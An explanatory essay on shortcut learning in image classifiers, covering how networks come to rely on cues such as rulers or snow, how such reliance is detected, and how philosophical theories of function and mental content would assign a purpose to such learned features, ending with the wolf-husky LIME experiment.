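# Shortcut-learning image classifiers and the difference between intended and acquired function

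## How an image classifier comes to use the wrong cue

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as melanoma or harmless mole, wolf or husky, or a score for how strongly the picture belongs to one. In shortcut learning, a classifier built to detect one thing comes to respond to something else that went with it in the training pictures. The standard examples are rulers beside skin tumours, marks on chest X-rays that differ between hospitals, and snow behind wolves. A classifier that relies on such a cue can do very well in testing and then miss the disease in a patient who has it without that cue. Shortcut learning also raises an older question about function. A heart is for pumping blood and a smoke alarm is for detecting smoke, but it is much less obvious what to say about a part of a classifier that its makers wanted for finding tumours and that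 training turned into a detector of rulers.

### Training on labelled pictures

These classifiers are neural networks built by supervised training. The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for "melanoma". To train the network, its makers collect thousands of pictures and label each with the output they want, 1 for melanoma and 0 for anything else, without specifying what a melanoma looks like.

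In each round of training, the network computes outputs for a batch of pictures, and a formula called the loss measures how far these outputs are from the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single picture is −ln(p), where p is the network's score for the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9 and 2.303 when p is 0.1. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. Over many rounds the network acquires features, which are internal quantities that vary with some property of the picture and affect the output.

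After training, the developers test the network on pictures they held out. This exposes a network that has only memorised individual training pictures.

An image classifier can learn the wrong cue because its training examples don't determine a single function. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a developer who has a loose idea of the function that should turn pictures into answers and uses training to approximate it. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of examples perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one training finds.

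### Target, label and correlate

In a toy experiment, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small three-layer network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In every training picture, a star stood at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape.

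The target, meaning what the makers wanted the network to detect, was shape. The label was the answer stored with each picture, "star" or "moon". Position was a correlate, meaning something in the pictures that goes with the label in the training data but is not the target. Invented scores for "star" can illustrate two rules the network might have learned, one that responds to shape and one that responds to position.

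| Picture | Label | Shape rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, top right (in training) | star | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moon, top left (in training) | moon | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Star, top left (never in training) | star | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two rules give the same output on every training picture, so they have the same loss, 0.105. Their losses differ only on the star in the wrong corner, where one rule has a loss of 0.105 and the other 2.303, but that picture was not in the training set. The loss depends only on the outputs and labels, and the outputs depend only on the picture and the weights, so the makers' intention is not an input to the loss. The labels match the intended target only if people label the pictures correctly. If someone had labelled a moon "star" by mistake, gradient descent would have pushed the output for that moon towards "star".

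When several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the loss must determine which one the network learns. One factor is the network's architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used this particular shortcut. Another factor is how easy each cue is to learn. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, and found that the networks learned colour quickly at the start and came to rely on the digit itself only later. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a cue became easier to learn as its correlation with the correct answer increased.

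Classifiers often learn to use the correlate instead of the target, even though the correlate is rarely perfect in real collections. Steinmann and colleagues note in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), that the target can be noisier in the images than the correlate, which makes the correlate the better predictor in that data. Geirhos and colleagues also observe that cross-entropy does little to push a network beyond a simple predictor once it has found one.

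Steinmann and colleagues describe two ways that correlated cues get into the data. Some correlations exist in the world. For example, water birds spend more time on water than land birds do. Others come from how people collected the pictures, as when one photographer signs all the water bird photos and nobody signs the land bird photos. In either case, whether a correlation is unwanted depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the intended cue and the bird's beak would be an unwanted one.

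### What researchers mean by "shortcut"

The current use of the term "shortcut learning" goes back to Geirhos and colleagues, who wanted one name for problems that researchers had studied separately under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces). They also describe an unpublished case of rats that appeared to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint.

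Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by narrowing down the set of all possible decision rules, where a decision rule is any mapping from pictures to answers. They first keep the rules that give the right answers on the training pictures. Of these, they keep the rules that also succeed on new pictures from the same source, which removes rules that only memorise the training pictures. A shortcut is a remaining rule that fails on pictures from a systematically different source, where the cue it uses no longer reliably accompanies the target, while the intended solution still works there. They concede that which rule is the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

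The meaning of "shortcut" has since drifted. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to the cue itself, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) applies it to the features that networks rely on. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders as names for one phenomenon. The older sense is worth keeping because it separates a ruler in a photograph from a classifier's rule that relies on rulers, and a photograph can contain a ruler without any network having acquired such a rule.

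The term has also spread beyond image classification. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that follow an irrelevant visual cue instead of a spoken or written instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) applies it to programs that predict which search algorithm will do best on a mathematical problem. It offers a formal definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but carries none once the program is in use. Strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape already determines the answer and position can add nothing. Li and colleagues note that the field still has no unified definition. They find three in use, which define a shortcut as anything that fails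 when the data change, anything that has only a non-causal link to the label, or anything that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt.

Bell and Wang coded 287 papers for why researchers object to the correlations they call spurious. In 44% of the papers, researchers objected that the correlation doesn't carry over to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human wouldn't use it (some papers included more than one objection). Only 4% of the papers used a causal definition of spuriousness, as statisticians do. All four common objections depend on what people want from the network, and none describes a defect that could be found in the training data alone.

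### Why good test scores do not reveal a shortcut

Medical studies mostly report a classifier's performance as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

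If a cue that is not a sign of the disease appears in the images of 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones, a classifier that responds only to that cue has an AUC of 0.75. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. The probability that only the diseased patient has the cue is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The probability of a tie, where both patients have the cue or neither does, is 0.375, so the AUC is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75. If the cue appears in the images of 95% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones, the AUC is 0.95.

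An internal test uses new images from the same source as the training images, so those percentages stay the same and the AUC is still misleadingly high. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that developers also choose between candidate networks on such data, so a shortcut can go undetected in both model selection and the final test. Keeping training and test images separate doesn't prevent this. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated pictures whose developers had split the data correctly. In both sets, however, one online service had processed all the real photographs and another had processed all the synthetic ones, so traces of the processing distinguished real from synthetic.

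Sorting the test cases by whether the cue and the label agree reveals the shortcut. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) report that a chest X-ray classifier had an AUC of 0.995 where the two agreed and 0.226 where they disagreed. But sorting the cases requires already suspecting the cue and having a record of which images contain it.

### Four ways to find out which cue a classifier uses

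The evidence in the well-known cases comes from four sources, and much of the confusion about these cases comes from treating weak evidence as strong.

A heatmap colours the parts of a picture according to their estimated contribution to the classifier's output. If it highlights a ruler, that is a reason to suspect that the classifier is using the ruler as a cue. The heatmap shows where in the picture the score came from. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that this leaves out what the network does with that region.

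Heatmaps can also mislead about which region of an image a network uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images so that they knew which networks relied on the artefacts. Heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation did poorly at revealing an artefact that the user didn't know to look for, especially an inconspicuous one such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the network did not use. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that a second program, trained to compare heatmaps, could tell with great certainty whether a network relied on a planted cue, even from maps in which a human would notice nothing. Heatmaps may therefore contain the information, but this helps little when the evidence is a few maps that an author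 looked at. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) treats it as established that looking at a map is not enough to judge whether it is accurate.

Researchers can add a cue to an image or remove it, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the classifier's output changes. If it does, the cue has a causal effect on the output, which a heatmap alone cannot show. Heatmaps can be tested the same way. For *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), researchers covered one small patch of an X-ray at a time, running the model 256 times per case, to see whether the patches a heatmap marked as important affected the output.

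A stronger test puts the cue in conflict with the target. *When Listening Becomes Easier* reports an experiment that trained a robot with instruction A always beside cue A and instruction B always beside cue B, then swapped the cues and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the cue. Tanaka and colleagues found an unusually clean way to change the inputs without changing the correct answer. Some search algorithms use only the order of the values they meet, so stretching the values while preserving their order does not change how the algorithms behave. A program that predicted the performance of two such algorithms accounted for 85% of the variation on the original problems but 23% on the stretched ones. A program restricted to inputs that stretching cannot alter accounted for 45% on both.

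Editing a cue out of an image is seldom a clear test of whether a classifier relies on it. Covering a ruler with a grey square produces a kind of image that the network wasn't trained on, and the output may change for that reason. Even when an edit does show that the cue matters, the network can still be responding to the intended target as well.

An external test gives the classifier images from elsewhere, such as another hospital. A sharp fall in AUC means that something the classifier relied on no longer worked on the new images, but it doesn't identify what. Different machines, patients or labelling standards would also lower the score. A good score is weaker evidence than it seems if both hospitals put rulers beside suspicious moles, because the classifier could be relying on the rulers. Bell and Wang add that no rule works on every possible collection of images, so a demand that a classifier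 "generalise" is incomplete until someone specifies which images it should generalise to.

**Training sets with a controlled correlation.** Researchers can build several training sets that differ only in how often the cue and label occur together, train a network on each, and compare the results. Müller and Berens did this with cues that included handwriting thickness and patient sex, and found that a network's reliance on the cue depended on how strongly it correlated with the label in training. Of the four methods, this one bears most directly on why a network has the features it has, because researchers change what training rewards and observe the effect. However, it only tests networks trained for the experiment. Applying the conclusion to a classifier already used in a clinic requires assuming that its training data contained a similar correlation.

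Suppose four kinds of evidence agree that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers: a heat map highlights the ruler, adding a ruler raises the melanoma score, performance collapses in a clinic that doesn't use rulers, and networks trained with more rulers beside melanomas rely on them more. There would be little dispute about what the learned feature responds to. But the classifier's makers wanted a melanoma detector and may have sold it as one, and a doctor may be reading its score as a sign of melanoma. It would still be unclear what the feature is for, since the cue has displaced the target.

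## What could make a learned feature have a function

Philosophers have argued over a very similar problem in frogs since the 1980s. Cells in a frog's visual system fire when a small dark thing moves across its field of vision, and their firing makes the frog snap at it. In the wild these things are often flies, so the frog eats. The philosophers disagree about whether the cells are for detecting flies, frog food, or small dark moving things.

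When an experimenter dangles a dark pellet in front of a frog and its cells fire, they have fired in error if their function is to detect food, but not if it is to detect small dark moving things. Likewise, when a classifier feature responds to a ruler beside a harmless mole, whether the response is an error depends on the feature's function.

More facts about the cells would probably not end the argument. In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan describes the evidence from toads, which catch prey in much the same way. Toads turn towards things that look like worms, meaning things of constant width and varying length that move along their longest axis. One class of midbrain cells, called T5-2 cells, responds to that pattern and produces the turn without further processing. Egan thinks this evidence decides the matter in favour of the visible pattern. But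 a philosopher who thinks the cells are for detecting food can accept all this evidence, because the dispute is over which fact about the cells determines what they are for.

Correlation isn't enough to determine a learned feature's function. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a small piece of texture. If correlation were enough, the cell would represent all of these at once. Correlation also gives no basis for calling a signal wrong, since a signal that both cats and foxes set off would simply mean "cat or fox". Most of the rival accounts of representation therefore add function to correlation.

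### Selection of and selection for

A corkscrew can hold a door open, but that isn't its function, as Rubner (2022) points out in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*. The usual way to separate functions from incidental uses is historical. Under Larry Wright's 1973 formula, which Rubner sets out, doing X is a function of a thing if it is a consequence of the thing's being there, and the thing is there because it does X. A heart pumps blood and can also help a doctor make a diagnosis, but only pumping explains why animals have hearts.

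A thing's selected-effect function is an effect that explains why a process of selection kept or spread it. Besides natural selection, many philosophers count learning as such a process, and most count a toolmaker's deliberate choice. They usually consider only recent selection, because otherwise a penguin's flippers would still have the function of flight, for which its ancestors' wings were selected.

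Elliott Sober drew a further distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), between selection *of* and selection *for*, using a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube divided by shelves, with holes that get smaller from one shelf to the next towards the bottom. It contains balls of several sizes, and all the balls of one size have the same colour. After enough shaking, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness. Colour had no effect, since a small red ball would have fallen through and a large green one would have stuck.

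Jerry Fodor objected to selected-effect accounts of the frog by imagining a pond where every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. Snapping at flies there would have been exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. Fodor concluded that biology lets us describe the function either way, so the content of the frog's signal depends on which description we choose.

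Sober's toy gives part of a reply, because it shows that two properties can always occur together while only one of them has any effect. In the frog's case, it made no difference that the prey belonged to the fly order, since an equally nourishing beetle of the same size and colour would have served just as well. Two other properties did make a difference, because the prey's appearance set off the snap and its nutrients kept the frog alive.

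The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this problem with an imagined population of antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture made them healthier and more fertile. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. Sober's distinction rules out properties that played no causal role in selection, but several can remain.

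The same thing happened in the stars and moons network. Its output depended on a drawing's position, but the drawing was labeled "star" because of its shape. Training kept the weights because the output matched the label, so position and shape both affected which weights it kept.

### What sets the signal off, and what its user needs

On Karen Neander's account, a sensory signal is about the cause that the system was selected for responding to with that signal. Frogs whose eyes responded to small dark moving things ate more, so selection favoured that response. A frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The signal therefore means "small dark moving thing".

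The light bouncing off the fly also causes the signal, so this needs an addition. Neander answered that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the signal is about the object.

Her account fits vision scientists' general assumption that the brain represents surface features before deeper properties such as edibility. One objection is that it implies the frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake, though a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand has. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Todd Ganson, is that people judge distance partly from cues that are statistically correlated with it but not caused by it. If a signal can only be about its causes, those perceptions aren't about distance. This objection matters for classifiers because some correlates are also merely statistical,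 such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds.

Egan raises a more basic doubt, arguing that scientists can explain how a toad catches prey by finding out what its T5-2 cells respond to and what they do next, without knowing their history of selection. By the same reasoning, someone who has shown that a feature responds to rulers and raises the melanoma score has already explained how the classifier works, and "it is for detecting rulers" adds nothing. This seems right about how classifiers work, but it leaves out why the feature exists, which training does explain.

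Ruth Millikan looked instead at what happens to the signal after it is sent. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, sets out the standard version of her account. A signal passes from a producer to a consumer, which is whatever acts on the signal. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that launches the tongue. To find out what the signal means:

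1. Identify the consumer's function. The tongue mechanism is for getting food into the frog.
2. Look at the past occasions when the consumer performed that function and so helped to preserve mechanisms of its kind.
3. Ask which condition has to appear in the simplest explanation of those successes. There had to be food where the tongue went, so the signal means "food here".

A condition can help explain how something performs its function even if that condition is rarely met. Most sperm never meet an egg, but the presence of an egg still helps explain how sperm do their job. A signal can therefore mean "food" even if most things that trigger it are inedible.

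Artiga's example of the red-backed salamander is closer to a classifier that relies on a correlate. The salamander forages less when it detects certain odours in the water, which usually come from predators such as garter snakes. A mechanism inside it responds to the odour, but foraging less helped only when a predator was near, so on Millikan's account the mechanism's signal means that a predator is near.

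Critics argue that Millikan's account gives absurd results. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from snapping, so perhaps its signal means "oxygen here". Millikan's defenders answer that only conditions specific to the signal count. But the frog also needed the fly to be free of infection and no crow to be nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of signalling them. This reply makes the signal's content depend partly on what its producer can detect, which brings her account closer to Neander's.

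The difference between the two accounts is clearest in Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, a species he invented. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are no snorf here, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a group of them to get to a red flag. Pietroski found this absurd, but Millikan accepted it, arguing that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it.

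The mechanism in a kimu is much like a shortcut. It responds to red, but it exists because red went with safety. On Neander's account, the mechanism's state is about red, because that is what the mechanism can detect, while on Millikan's it is about safety, because that is what the mechanism's success depended on.

### What learning adds

Classifiers acquire their features by training, so accounts that give learning a special role apply to them more directly. In Fred Dretske's account, a state indicates a condition only if, in the relevant circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication alone can't account for error. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

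He then found a version of Fodor's problem in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upward and kill them. The magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

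In 1986, Dretske argued that learning can settle what an inner state is about. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list covers all the signs its inner state could come to respond to, so the state must be about the thing itself. On the resulting view, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period. Dretske later accepted that some content doesn't require learning, since some perception is innate, but he still held that the kind of content that explains behaviour does.

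Philosophers dispute whether learning solves the problem of the bacteria. Dretske's account of indication is also very strict, because a feature indicates a condition only if its response makes that condition certain. If rulers accompany 95% of the melanomas in a training set and 5% of the harmless moles, a feature that responds to rulers can indicate a ruler in this sense, but not a melanoma, since some harmless moles also appear with rulers.

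In 2018 Nicholas Shea proposed an account without the requirement of certainty. He held that a representing system normally has three characteristics. First, it produces some outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. Second, something has stabilised that outcome, such as natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival. Third, the system produces the outcome using internal parts that stand in useful relations to the environment, often correlations. When a part's correlation with a condition explains the system's success at its task, the part represents that condition.

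Shea also allows a designer's purpose to take the place of stabilisation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses Shea's broad account to argue that the functions relevant to representation can come from learning and design as well as evolution.

Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light counts, if only barely, as producing an outcome robustly. Because his account resembles Millikan's, it may also inherit the problem of the infected fly. For classifiers, the task itself is hard to identify. Shea's account allows the task of a network trained on stars and moons to be either matching stored answers, which it was trained to do, or recognising shapes, which its makers intended.

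Not everyone thinks Fodor's problem needs solving. Daniel Dennett regards this kind of indeterminacy as harmless. Nicholas Agar combined the candidate meanings, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Karl Bergman has argued that indeterminacy is acceptable in the frog's case because it is more like ordinary vagueness than a radical failure of meaning. He thinks the indeterminacy doesn't extend to human thoughts.

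### What the makers wanted, and what someone wants explained

Unlike a frog, a classifier has makers, and a natural view is that an artifact's function is whatever its makers intend. This view explains why a broken corkscrew is still for removing corks. It also implies that a classifier built to find melanoma is for finding melanoma, regardless of what it learns.

A well-known objection in the philosophy of mind is that intentions can't help explain how anything comes to be about anything, because an intention is itself a mental state that is about something. But we can still appeal to intentions if we only want to explain what a classifier is for, because its human makers already have them.

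The makers of a classifier choose its training pictures, labels and architecture, but nobody chooses its individual features, and often nobody knows what they respond to. The makers intend the classifier as a whole to do a certain job. It is much less clear that this intention gives a function to a feature that responds to rulers, in the way that a watchmaker's intention gives a function to each gear.

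Robert Cummins proposed a different account in 1975. To explain a complex capacity of a whole system, people break it down into the activities of the parts, and a part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. The heart's function is to pump because pumping is its contribution to circulation. A part needs no history of selection to have a function, so the parts of a frog or a network that appeared by accident five minutes ago would have functions, though they would have none on a selected-effect account.

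A drawback of Cummins's account is that functions change with the explainer's interest. If someone wants to explain how a classifier gets a high AUC on pictures from its own clinic, the function of a ruler feature is to raise the scores of pictures with rulers in them. If someone wants to explain how it finds melanomas in a clinic that never uses rulers, the same feature may have no function. Defenders of selected-effect functions also object that a part can't contribute by doing something it is unable to do, so Cummins's account has trouble explaining how a diseased heart is still supposed to pump.

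### Philosophers who have applied these accounts to neural networks

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an invented network that blinks when someone shows it a photograph of a stop sign. Its training guarantees only that it responds to some property that most of the positive pictures had and most of the negative ones lacked. That property might be a very complicated pattern in the pixels that no language has a word for. Cappelen and Dever point out that two networks trained on the same pictures can end up responding to different properties, because training includes some randomness. A stop sign with a few bits of coloured tape on it may lack the property a network responds to. They add that if the network then fails to blink, it is wrong to call this a misclassification unless the network was a stop sign detector to begin with.

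Cappelen and Dever also list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose. The purpose might come from the designers' intentions or from whatever plays the role for the system that survival plays for an animal, or it might belong to the people and the system together. They don't choose between these, but suggest choosing the one that would let the people who interpret the system gain the most knowledge from it.

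Goldstein and Levinstein apply the historical view to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that training is a form of artificial selection, and that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They add that a network trained only to predict the next word might come to represent the world as a means to that end. But the weights' role in reducing the loss doesn't determine whether their function is to detect the target or its correlate. In the stars and moons network, that role included both responding to position and, by doing so, giving high scores to pictures labelled "star".

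Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based account like Millikan's to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Mallory argues that the list for "dog" describes the contexts in which the word appears, not dogs. So even on a consumer-based account, what an embedding describes can be closely tied to the training task and somewhat removed from what people later want to use it for.

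*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) comes closest to Sober's distinction. It compares two stages in the training of a language model. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, and its weights change according to how probable each word is given the words before it. Sensible continuations tend to be probable, so this stage yields sensible text without selecting for sense. If a false continuation were the probable one, its falsehood would make no difference to training. In the later stage, called fine-tuning, training tends to penalise inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate.

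### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

All the historical accounts assume that training selects features in something like the way evolution selects hearts. One reason to doubt this is that natural selection works on a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of descendants, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network that doesn't compete or reproduce. Also, unlike mutations, the changes gradient descent makes aren't random.

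The lack of randomness seems to be the weaker half of this objection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) concedes that the gradient biases the variation but says there is little harm in counting biased search as cumulative selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the difference doesn't matter to function, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. A toolmaker's choices aren't random either, and most philosophers who hold the historical view accept that those choices confer functions.

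The lack of a population is a harder problem. Justin Garson responds by broadening the notion of selection to include cases where some things persist and others don't, even though nothing makes copies of itself. Garson wanted to include processes in the brain, so that selection among neural structures could confer functions. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent in similar terms. A large network starts with widely varied random weights, and training amplifies the patterns that reduce error and diminishes the others. On this view, patterns of weights compete within one network.

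A small calculation shows what this competition rewards. Suppose a network's last layer has one weight for each feature, and that each feature is either on (1) or off (0) for a given picture. With cross-entropy loss and the usual conversion of totals into scores between 0 and 1, one picture pushes a feature's weight in proportion to

(y − p) × a

where y is 1 if the label is "star" and 0 if it is "moon", p is the network's current score for "star", and a is the feature's activity. Take 50 stars and 50 moons, and let every score start at 0.5. A position feature is on for 45 of the stars and 5 of the moons. Its total push is 45 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 20. A shape feature is less reliable because the drawings are blurry, and it is on for 40 stars and 10 moons. Its push is 40 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 15. Training at first strengthens the position feature more.

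Suppose someone shuffles the positions of the drawings so that position no longer correlates with the label. The position feature is then on for about 25 stars and 25 moons, and its push falls to about zero. This is Sober's test with the small red ball. The position feature's weight grew because position correlated with the label, and the shape of the drawings affected that weight only through y. Researchers who train networks on datasets with different correlations run the same test on a larger scale.

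Gradient descent seems able to satisfy Wright's formula, since the position feature has its strong weight because it responds to position in pictures where position correlates with the label. A reader who thinks functions require selection from a population can still point to the candidate networks among which developers choose, though that choice selects whole networks and not single features.

The coloured-digit networks learned colour first. If only recent selection counts towards function, as with the penguin's flippers, a colour feature in these networks could have a function early in training and lose it by the end.

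### What the answer depends on

If training does count as selection, the accounts imply the following about a feature that responds to position in the stars and moons network.

| Account | What determines the function | What the position feature is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | What selection favoured it for responding to | Detecting a drawing in one of the two "star" corners |
| Millikan | What had to be true for its consumer to succeed | Signalling "labelled star", if the consumer is the rest of the network |
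| Dretske | What it indicated when learning recruited it | Indicating the corner and the star, which never separated in training |
| Shea | The correlation that explains success at the task | Representing stars if the task was recognising shapes, and labels if the task was matching them |
| Makers' intention | What the makers wanted | Recognising stars, if the intention reaches the feature at all |
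| Cummins | Its contribution to the capacity under analysis | Raising the score when the drawing is in one of those corners |

Millikan's verdict depends on who or what the consumer is. Suppose a person sorts drawings by the network's scores and keeps doing so because it has worked well. That success required actual stars, so the score the person reads would mean "star". A doctor who reads a melanoma score might be a consumer in the same way, but only if the doctor came to rely on the score through past success with it, not just by trusting a product label.

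These verdicts can't be carried over to a real classifier without knowing five things about it.

- **What was the target?** The makers' intention settles this, but they may have intended something vaguer than the disease named in a paper's title.
- **What was the label, and who or what supplied it?** If the labels depart from the target in a systematic way, even a classifier that matches them perfectly is doing something other than what its makers wanted.
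- **What was the correlate, and how closely did it go with the label?** A correlate that appears with 60% of positive pictures and 50% of negative ones gives training little to reward.
- **What is the evidence that the classifier used the correlate?** A correlate that was present in the pictures but had no effect on the output gave the feature no function on any of these accounts.
- **Where do the correlate and the target separate?** Until there is an image with one and without the other, Fodor's pond describes the classifier's situation exactly. Once there is such an image, the accounts disagree about whether the classifier's answer to it is a mistake.

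## Wolves, huskies and snow

In 2016, three researchers at the University of Washington trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it learned to detect snow. They had chosen the photographs to produce this result because they needed a bad classifier for an experiment on people, although many people tell the story as a warning about careless data collection.

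### A classifier made to fail

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single output of any classifier. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of segments covered by a flat colour.
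3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Fit a simple linear formula that predicts the score from which segments are still visible, with the copies closest to the original counting most.

Each segment's coefficient in this formula estimates its contribution to the score. The user then sees the segments with the largest coefficients, as a kind of heatmap.

Ribeiro and his co-authors wanted to know whether such explanations help people notice a classifier's faults, so they needed a classifier with a fault they already knew about. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran these through Inception, a neural network Google had already trained on a large image collection, and took the numbers from its first max-pooling layer. This layer is near the start of the network, where each number describes only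 a small patch of the picture. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers. This simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

They then tested the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. They write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on the 60 photographs or how many of the 20 training pictures showed wolves.

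The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs, five of wolves and five of huskies, with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had worked out what the classifier was using.

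| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from being asked twice. The classifier's two mistakes were also a strong hint, and 12 students mentioned snow before seeing any explanations. Still, the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the explanations probably caused most of it.

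This is evidence about the students and about LIME, but it provides very little information about how often a classifier learns the background when nobody has arranged for it to.

### How the story lost its set-up

Ribeiro explained where the idea came from in a podcast interview, Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*. Machine learning lecturers like to tell of a military network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks but failed in use, because all the tank photographs were taken at the same time of day. Ribeiro said he didn't know how true the story was, and that his group had tried to replicate it with dogs and wolves. He said people who saw the classifier's answers thought it looked at the animals' eyes or noses, although his group had trained it "to detect snow in the background".

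The tank story is probably false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions back to 1992 and finds that their details conflict and that none leads to a primary source. The same page shows that retellings have begun to distort the husky experiment too. It quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a network "learned incorrectly" that wolves go with snow and dogs with grass, and points out that his source describes an experiment deliberately set up that way.

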